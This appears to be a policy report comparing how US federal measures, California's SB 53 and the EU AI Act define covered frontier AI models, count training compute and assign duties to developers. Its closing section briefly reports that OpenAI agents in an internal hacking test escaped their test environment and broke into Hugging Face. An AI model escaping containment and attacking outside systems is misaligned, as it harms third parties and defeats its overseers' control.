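The government reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only large companies have read the framework and that the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Small developers therefore know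 the least about whether the framework applies to them.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, supplies the missing description of covered models. It calls them general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, which is almost the Bletchley Declaration's wording. This isn't the order's test, though it may describe the models officials have dealt with so far. The description would include a leading model with little hacking ability, which would fail the order's test, and leave out a narrow hacking tool that might pass it.

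### How official selection worked in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls are legal limits on what people may supply to foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. In practice the public lost access to the models, perhaps because Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones. Access returned on 1 July.

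Next, on 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would have access at first. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though none does alone.

Unlike the definitions discussed so far, official selection covers a model if an authorized official decides to act on it. A law like California's instead covers any model that has the property it describes. Official selection in effect produces a list, and developers have to guess what the models on it have in common.

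In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos had exceptional cybersecurity abilities, and those abilities prompted the June order. Officials had 60 days to set the threshold. Before that period ended, and before they had finished the framework for selecting models, they acted against Mythos and Fable and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

Selection also affects models that officials haven't formally restricted. OpenAI agreed to a request, and the Center for American Progress thinks the company had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic. Any developer whose next model is about as good at hacking as Mythos now has reason to ask for permission, even if the law doesn't require it, so which models fall into the category in practice depends on how cautious companies are.

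Letting officials choose which models are covered has real advantages. They can examine the finished model instead of relying on a proxy, and they can respond to dangers nobody foresaw when the rules were written. A developer also can't escape coverage by keeping its training compute just under a limit. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the branch's action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

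But officials can also choose a model for reasons unrelated to the model itself. The administration had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and was trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Without published criteria or findings, outsiders can't tell whether the government selected Mythos because it was dangerous or because Anthropic had made it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Designation in the EU also relies on official judgement, but the European Commission must consider seven published criteria, and a provider can later ask it to reassess the model.

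### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, returns to defining frontier models by a numerical threshold. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other sponsors, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies SB 53's definitions of a foundation model and a frontier model nearly word for word, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. It has no capability test, and officials cannot add a model below the threshold.

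The bill differs from California's law mainly in how it measures companies. It has two upper tiers, and a developer must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to enter either of them. The figures cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates:

- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending.

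A startup that has trained a frontier model, with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending over three years, is a large frontier developer under the bill. It isn't one in California, which requires more than $500 million in revenue in one year. A software company that earned $900 million last year and spent $600 million on AI over three years meets California's definition but not the bill's. The federal test better identifies companies that are serious about building frontier models, since investors often pay for the training long before customers do. But a startup that spends $3 billion before it has any customers still avoids the upper tiers.

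California's definition of an affiliate includes companies under direct or indirect control, but the bill's definition refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the bill excludes a subsidiary that its parent company owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a developer could use it to argue that its parent's revenue and spending don't count.

The bill also changes SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone develop or release. This partly closes the gap in California's wording for cyberattacks that hackers closely supervise. Such an attack could count under the bill, provided the model helped the hackers make or release a cyber weapon in ways they could not have learned from public sources.

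Under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to set them to cover all the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and no others, taking better algorithms into account. But better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the compute threshold, and the Under Secretary could not do that.

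The bill allows official selection, but only among models that meet its numerical threshold. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could come sooner but would expire after 45 days. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could seek a hearing and go to court.

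This would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A repeat of the June action would then need published law, a stated reason and an end date, unless the government gave some other ground. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, so neither the Secretary's emergency power nor the restriction on other federal powers would apply to it.

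The table compares the federal definitions.

| Definition | Compute | Capability | Company size | Choice by officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, main definition | No, but a minimum number of parameters | Yes, at dangerous tasks | No | Nobody named |
| Executive Order 14110, placeholder | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | No | No | Commerce could replace it |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Yes, at hacking | No | NSA director sets the threshold |
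| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | No | Decides the tier | Commerce could raise the thresholds |

Obernolte and Trahan had also backed an earlier, broader proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June. Its first title concerns frontier AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override the three state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would also block states from imposing duties of this kind, so any gap in its definitions could become a nationwide gap. The table leaves out the June draft's definitions, Trahan's later revision of the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act discussion draft, because their texts were not available for comparison.

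### The argument over 10^25

In October 2026 another draft bill began circulating in Congress, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attributed it to Anthropic and attacked it in a 17 October post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?", quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm startups.

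Sacks is right about the direction. If prices keep falling by 30% a year, the cost of 10^25 operations will drop from about $7 million in 2024 to about $800,000 in 2030 ($7 million × 0.7⁶), an ordinary expense for a startup with investors. "Most of Silicon Valley" is harder to believe, since companies that build products on somebody else's model don't train their own. A spending test like the FRONTIER Act's would also keep small companies out of the heavier tiers, whatever the compute threshold.

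There is also a decent argument for the lower number. If the compute needed for a given result has kept halving every year, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 needs only about 1.25 × 10^25 in late 2026 (10^26 × 0.5³). At that rate, a threshold of 10^25 today covers models roughly as capable as those Biden's order targeted. This doesn't show that such models still deserve special rules, and Sacks's use of "still" is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks they do.

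Safety advocates also criticized Anthropic's leaked bill, apparently the same draft, but from the opposite side, saying it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

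## How training compute is counted

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run rather than counting them one by one. They base the estimate on either the size of the model and its training data or the chips used. The European Commission describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines. California's SB 53 doesn't prescribe a method.

### Estimating from the model

For a typical language model, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (P) times the number of training tokens (D):

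C ≈ 6 × P × D

To process one token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU's threshold and less than 40% of California's.

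Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. P should include only these active parameters, because the rest aren't used in the computation. A model might have a trillion parameters, with 30 billion active for each token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU's threshold, while counting all of them gives 9 × 10^25, nine times the threshold. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but offers that formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. For other models, it has a more general formula, the number of passes through the network times the operations in each pass, which in effect counts only the active parameters.

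The formula also leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the amount of text the model takes in at once. According to a footnote in the annex, developers can neglect this work if the model has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. Practically every model meets this condition, since one-twelfth of even a million-token context is only about 83,000. This looks like a mistake, because the paper that the Commission cites for the formula, by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), compares the context with the model's width, which is far smaller than its number of parameters. The formula can therefore give a figure that is noticeably too low for a model trained on very long documents.

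### Estimating from the chips

The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the running time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. They fall short of it because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and utilisation is 35%. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 2.7 × 10^26 operations. The run passes the EU's threshold on its fourth day and California's on its 34th.

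Utilisation is the easiest of these numbers to get wrong. One of the European Commission's worked examples is an image model that took 200,000 A100 chip-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 10^23 FLOP, its threshold for general-purpose models. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold.

The peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts operations equally regardless of precision, so a developer that trained in 8-bit but used the 16-bit speed in its estimate could report about half the true figure.

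The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider honestly believes it is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that took 1.15 × 10^25, though it would have to notify the Commission once it learned the real number. SB 53 has no margin of error, so in theory exceeding its threshold by a single operation makes a model a frontier model.

### What goes into the total

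Developers do a lot of computing besides the main training run, and a model near a threshold can fall on either side depending on how much of that computing counts. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission's general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. For the lower 10^23 threshold, it counts only computing that directly changes the model's parameters.

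In California, the training compute total "shall include" the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model (section 22757.11(i), as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). "Include" suggests the list may be incomplete, but the Act doesn't specify what else counts.

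| Computing used for | EU, 10^25 threshold | California |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, though the annex doesn't name it | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded data | No rule |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Doesn't count | No rule |
| Training models that the developer then merges | Counts | No clear rule |
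| Training a separate model to grade answers | Doesn't count | No clear rule |
| Failed experiments | Doesn't count | No rule |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Doesn't count | No rule |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Doesn't count | No rule |

**Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts a task many times, a person or program grades the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to favour what scored well. The computing for these adjustments clearly counts under both the EU and California rules. The attempts can also take a great deal of computing, though many teach the model very little. For synthetic data, the Commission says that a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing used to generate all 100, which suggests that every attempt counts too. In California, the phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning also seems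 broad enough to cover the attempts.

**Synthetic data** is training material that an AI model has written. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, because it requires no backward pass. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 8 × 10^24 operations to write 10 trillion tokens, which is four-fifths of the EU's threshold before the new model's training begins. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text.

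A developer can merge several trained models into a new one by averaging their parameters. In the EU, the new model's training compute includes the compute used to train all the models that went into it. In California, merging might be a "material modification" of an earlier model, but the Act refers to one original training run, and a merged model has several.

**Failed runs.** The Commission leaves out compute that helped only by teaching the staff something, giving exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data as examples. It doesn't mention full-sized training runs that a developer abandons, but the same reasoning would exclude them. If the developer keeps a partly trained model from an abandoned run and continues training it, the compute used to train it up to that point should count, because the final model builds on it.

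**Repeated calculations.** To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations to the usual six, so the chips could perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations in a run that counts as 9 × 10^24 in the EU. California has no rule for this, so a developer there could defend either number.

The gaps in California's definition can decide whether a model is covered. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations for a chatbot model's main training run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 10^25 to generate private synthetic training data. The total exceeds the 10^26 threshold only if the synthetic data is counted, which raises it from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. The most natural reading of "the original training run" excludes data preparation, but a cautious company would probably count it.

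### Fine-tuning someone else's model

In the EU, a company that downloads a model and trains it further becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which means training the whole model on more than 5.2 trillion additional tokens. Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than this, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

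If the company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. This fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. For a model with systemic risk that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the main rule's figure is 10^26 FLOP, about thirty times the fallback figure.

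Companies often fine-tune closed models through the original developer's service, without holding the parameters. In that case the Commission may decide that the original developer made the modification, because control of the parameters is an important factor.

If a company's modification of a systemic-risk model passes the one-third mark, the modified model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the company must notify the Commission. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. *Beyond Training* points out that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A company that did this with 10^21 operations might create far more danger than one that used 10^25 to teach the model tax law. Because the one-third rule is only indicative, the Commission could still conclude that the smaller modification had significantly changed the systemic risk.

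Apparently, two companies can also take a model past the systemic-risk threshold without either having to notify the Commission. Suppose one develops a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The second company added only 22% of the original compute, so by the rule of thumb it is not a provider. The first company's total doesn't include compute that the second used on its own account.

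California has no one-third rule, so whether its law covers a company that modifies a model depends on the definition of "frontier developer". Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model that was trained with 3 × 10^26. The modified model is a frontier model because the total includes the original training run. But a frontier developer must have trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. This company has used only 1% of that amount, so it does not appear to qualify.

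The better reading is that fine-tuners are outside the law unless they use more than 10^26 operations themselves. Someone could argue that the company does meet the threshold, because the definition refers back to the section that adds the original run to later modifications. But that reading makes the words "the person has used" nearly meaningless. It would also make anybody who fine-tunes a very large open-weight model on a few thousand examples a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies.

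Under that reading, if one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^25, the finished model is a frontier model, but neither company used enough computing to be a frontier developer.

### Distillation

Developers call the larger model in distillation the "teacher" and the smaller one the "student". The teacher's outputs are often private synthetic data, and the European Commission requires the student's developer to count the compute used to generate such data. The developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher.

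Suppose a student model with 50 billion parameters is trained on 10 trillion tokens generated by a teacher model with 400 billion. Training the student takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the tokens takes another 8 × 10^24, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. If the developer first makes the tokens publicly available online, generating them no longer counts, and the total for the same student drops to 3 × 10^24. Publishing the tokens just to avoid a notification would give every competitor a valuable data set, but a developer that already planned to publish them gets the exemption without giving up anything more.

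A developer that bought training tokens from a rival's chatbot service may be unable to calculate the compute used to generate them, because it probably doesn't know how many parameters the rival's model has.

A company that distils its own model faces a different uncertainty. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life, and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where a model ends. So a small version of a company's flagship could legally be the same model, and count as having systemic risk however little computing it took. But under the annex, the flagship's training doesn't count towards the small version's total. The Commission does not explain how the two positions fit together.

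In California, when a student model is distilled from a teacher, the compute used to train the teacher almost certainly doesn't count toward the student's total. Distillation leaves the teacher unchanged, so it is hard to call it a modification of the teacher, and the student has its own original training run. New York's legislators wrote a clause to address this problem but later deleted it. The one exception is a student that starts from an existing model. The compute used to train that model would then count, but it is usually small.

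### The dispute over compute as a test

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an initial filter. According to *Beyond Training*, Hooker (2024) considers compute thresholds shortsighted because the link between compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, so more compute doesn't reliably bring more risk. Some of a model's abilities also come from how people use it after training.

There is good evidence that compute matters on average. In a study for the European Commission's research centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly went with fewer prediction errors. They consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

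The averages hide some unusual cases, including one among the European Commission's own examples. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The smaller model is therefore above the threshold for general-purpose models, while the larger one is below it. The Commission doesn't compare their abilities, but few people would expect the smaller model to be more capable.

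Hooker's objection has become stronger since 2024. Erben and colleagues report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities has weakened, partly because developers now get large improvements from later stages of training. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute on those later stages to improve the model's reasoning. Both the EU and California count this later training, but that only partly solves the problem, because the total counts every operation equally, while an operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model far more, or far less, than one spent on pre-training.

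They also found that compute helps predict a model's overall performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict its performance on any single task. This finding is more damaging for laws about catastrophic risk, because helping a novice make a nerve agent is a single task. A lawmaker who knows that a model took 10^26 operations to train therefore knows something about its general ability but much less about the particular ability that prompted the law.

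In response, Erben and colleagues would use the compute threshold only to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models, without expecting it to track a particular level of capability. This narrower aim is sensible because the biggest training runs tend to produce the leading models.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that thresholds based only on compute depart significantly from the AI Act's original definition of AI systems, which was neutral between technologies and depended on context. The complaint is fair, but it isn't clear what neutral test a company could apply before training.

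By September 2026, *Beyond Training* found broad agreement in the research that compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but inadequate as an entire legal regime. In its example, one model needs 10^26 training operations to gain an ability that another model, which does more work on each question, could gain with perhaps only 10^24. If that is right, Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to California than to the EU, because only the EU lets officials correct the classification of models that the threshold misclassifies.

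### Who can check a developer's figure

The EU, American and British approaches have all relied on training compute figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but they have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. With a closed model, outsiders can't check either number.

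Comparing the two estimates is a useful check. Suppose a developer reports a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens, which gives 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its records also show 20,000 chips running for 30 days at a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, which gives 2 × 10^25. Most of the chip time may have gone to failed experiments, which don't count, or the developer may have left out most of the tokens. An official who saw the discrepancy would know to ask about both possibilities. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates for this reason. The Commission lets providers choose one, though they must document their method and assumptions.

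Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could catch a developer that lied about its compute, but it would also flag distilled models and models trained with more efficient methods.

Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and Ansari rates this kind of check as feasible today. Software can also recognise AI training from a computing cluster's activity, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud records don't cover a company that trains in its own data centre, and if a company splits a run between several providers, someone has to combine their records to find the total.

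Chips that count their own operations would avoid these problems. Some chips already have counters, but these are meant for debugging, and a dishonest owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough of them were in use.

For now, the EU has the stronger legal powers. The AI Office can demand documents and get access to models for evaluation, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best source because a training run of this size is hard to hide from the people working on it. But its capacity is limited. The evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

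SB 53 requires developers to publish basic facts about a new frontier model, but they don't have to disclose the training compute that made it a frontier model. A developer that keeps its models just under the 10^26 threshold doesn't have to publish even those basic facts. The legislature was aware that checking would be difficult. It requires California's Department of Technology to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered when it makes its yearly recommendations on the definitions.

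## Which developers are covered, and from what moment

A law that classifies models by training compute must also identify the people or companies that have legal duties. The EU classifies the model and puts the duties on its provider, whoever that is. California classifies the model and then sorts developers into two tiers by revenue. Another approach is to define only the companies, without classifying models.

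Whether a rule covers models or companies matters when a company has more than one model. If a developer has a flagship trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and a dozen small models trained with 10^24 each, a rule about models applies only to the flagship. A rule about companies can also apply to the small models, data centre security and the vetting of new employees.

### The case for defining companies

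In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

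Part of their case is that one model's compute is a poor trigger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that "thinks" before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, but California's SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. A company can also run hundreds of small models as a team, which may be more dangerous than one big model even though each member is below the threshold.

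A model above the threshold might also invent a more efficient design that its developer uses to train a successor with less compute than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should be covered because a covered model helped create it, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did much of the work. A legislature could answer such questions, but new techniques would keep raising more. A test based on the company's annual spending avoids most of them.

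They also argue that much of the risk doesn't come from any single model. A spy could steal an algorithm and use it to build powerful models elsewhere, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. Two of a company's models could also be dangerous together if one is very good at working on its own but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other is weaker but has that knowledge.

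Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so American law regulates drugs one product at a time. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky, so regulators supervise the whole bank. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites the example of the Federal Reserve, which gives extra scrutiny to US banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

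Under a company-based law, it also matters less when a model counts as new. Developers constantly retrain, combine and repackage their models. SB 53 (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025) requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a modification is substantial. Nobody would have to decide this if the law instead required companies to report at regular intervals on whatever they had discovered.

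### What a spending test misses

The California report objects to general tests of company size because a small company can build a dangerous model. The same objection applies to a spending test. If 10^26 operations cost $49 million in 2026, as assumed earlier, a company could train twenty models of that size in a year and spend less than $1 billion on computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They suggest a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

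A spending test also relies on vague definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has to describe which AI spending counts, and it uses the phrases "a wide range of intellectual tasks" and "typical human cognition". A carmaker that spends $3 billion on driverless cars could probably conclude that it isn't covered. A search company would have to decide how much of its engineers' time counted, so the argument would be about its accounts instead of its models.

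The US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, a body that would make binding rules for its own members. An article in Lawfare proposes that the rules should bind all frontier AI developers, which would still require someone to decide which developers count as frontier.

Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries so that none reaches the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt this would work, because courts can already treat related companies as one, and so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious.

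They also consider mixed tests, such as one that would cover any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and spends a certain amount each year. The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act work roughly like this, as does the upper tier of SB 53, except that SB 53 uses revenue instead of spending.

### Three developers and California's revenue line

The venture capital firm a16z argues for revenue thresholds in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*. The firm invests in startups, which would benefit from such thresholds. The three hypothetical developers below are all frontier developers because each has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

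A laboratory in San Francisco has $4 billion from investors and $10 million a year in revenue. Investors' money isn't revenue, so the laboratory is in California's lower tier. If it keeps its model secret and uses it only for research, it has hardly any duties beyond reporting serious incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in a year. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would not cover it, because its revenue is too low.

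**A foreign developer of open-weight models.** Suppose a Chinese company lets anyone download its model. SB 53's definitions don't mention where a developer is based, whereas New York's law requires some connection with the state. Under SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so posting the parameters online counts. On paper, the company has the same duties as a Californian one, though California would struggle to collect a penalty if it had no staff or property in the United States. Its tier depends on its total revenue, since the Act doesn't limit the figure to sales in California. A giant internet company would be in the upper tier, while a specialised laboratory that gives its models away might well be in the lower one.

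SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own when determining whether it is a large frontier developer. A laboratory with 40 employees and $5 million in revenue would therefore qualify if it belonged to a retailer with $50 billion in revenue, because the retailer controls the laboratory and so is its affiliate. This makes sense because the retailer can pay for compliance. Minority investors are harder to classify because the Act doesn't define "control". A cloud company that owns 30% of a laboratory and supplies all its chips has a lot of influence over it, but probably doesn't control it.

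Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some critics worry companies will restructure to avoid the revenue threshold, or keep their models just below the compute threshold. The affiliate rule makes it hard to hide revenue in another company because it adds up the revenue of related companies, but it doesn't add up their compute. If two sister companies each do part of a model's training and neither passes the compute threshold alone, arguably neither is a frontier developer. A court might well treat the two as one company, though the definition doesn't require it.

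Revenue also counts a year late, because the Act uses the figure for the preceding calendar year. A company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2028. Likewise, a "large" company whose sales collapse remains "large" until the following January. The delay is useful because a company knows what it earned last year but can only guess what it will earn this year.

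The Act is less clear about takeovers. If the retailer bought the laboratory in June, the natural reading is that the retailer's revenue from the previous year would count immediately. But the Act could also mean that revenue counts only from companies that were already affiliates during that year.

The EU's classification doesn't depend on revenue. All three models are well above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU presumes that each has high-impact capabilities. Each developer has the same duties if it puts its model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not the model is free. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from the model's distribution, a company that still builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider.

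The maximum fine depends on revenue. It is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a laboratory with $10 million in annual revenue, the maximum would be €15 million, which is more than it earns in a year.

California may still change which companies SB 53 covers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, treats coverage as one of the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. The report's advisers included Ball, who now works at OpenAI.

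### When the duties begin

California's law covers a company from the start of a training run meant to use more than 10^26 operations, even if the company hasn't released anything. But many of the law's duties concern "frontier models", and it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than that number of operations.

In the earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 90 days, the run passes 10^26 operations on its 34th day. If the partly trained model caused a serious incident on day 20, the company would already be a frontier developer, but it could argue that no frontier model was involved. The Act is probably better read as covering the model from the start, because it also refers to a person who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model.

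Only some of the duties in California depend on release. A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys the model. Letting employees use the model or giving it to an outside company mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment. But a large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists among the changes that narrowed the bill.

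In the EU, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or once it becomes known that the model will, which can be before training starts. It is much less clear when the other duties begin.

Several parts of the AI Act suggest that its duties begin when a model is released. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. In a legal commentary published by Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying argues that these definitions together leave unreleased models outside the duties to test models and report incidents. On this reading, the Act oddly requires a company to notify the Commission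 about something that isn't yet a general-purpose AI model in law.

Other parts of the EU AI Act suggest that the duties begin earlier. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as its release and use. Stan reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Perhaps the best way to reconcile these provisions is that a company has duties during development if it intends to release the model. But a company can change its mind, and an official would have trouble proving what it intended.

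### Internal use in the EU

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, the duties should not apply to a company's use of its own model if that use is purely internal, is not essential for providing a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use that fails any of these conditions as placing the model on the market. A company is therefore covered if it uses an unreleased model to screen job applicants, which affects their rights, or if it needs the model to run a service for its customers.

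The recital then says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. This could mean that the exception for internal use applies only to less advanced models. But the next sentence excludes models that a company uses before release solely for research, development and prototyping, without saying whether that exclusion covers models with systemic risk. Recitals also can't override the Act's articles.

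This matters most for companies that use their best models to speed up their own AI research. That may be the most consequential internal use, and it is also the easiest to classify as "research and development".

The table shows how the two laws apply to a company that California classes as a large frontier developer and that trains a model above both thresholds.

| Stage | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
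| The company plans the training run | Not covered yet | Must notify the Commission within two weeks |
| Training begins | Becomes a frontier developer | Other duties disputed |
| Employees use the model for AI research | Internal-use and incident duties | Other duties disputed |
| The company needs the model to run a customer service | Internal-use and incident duties | Counts as placing on the market |
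| The company releases the model | Transparency report due | All duties apply |

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal hacking test escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

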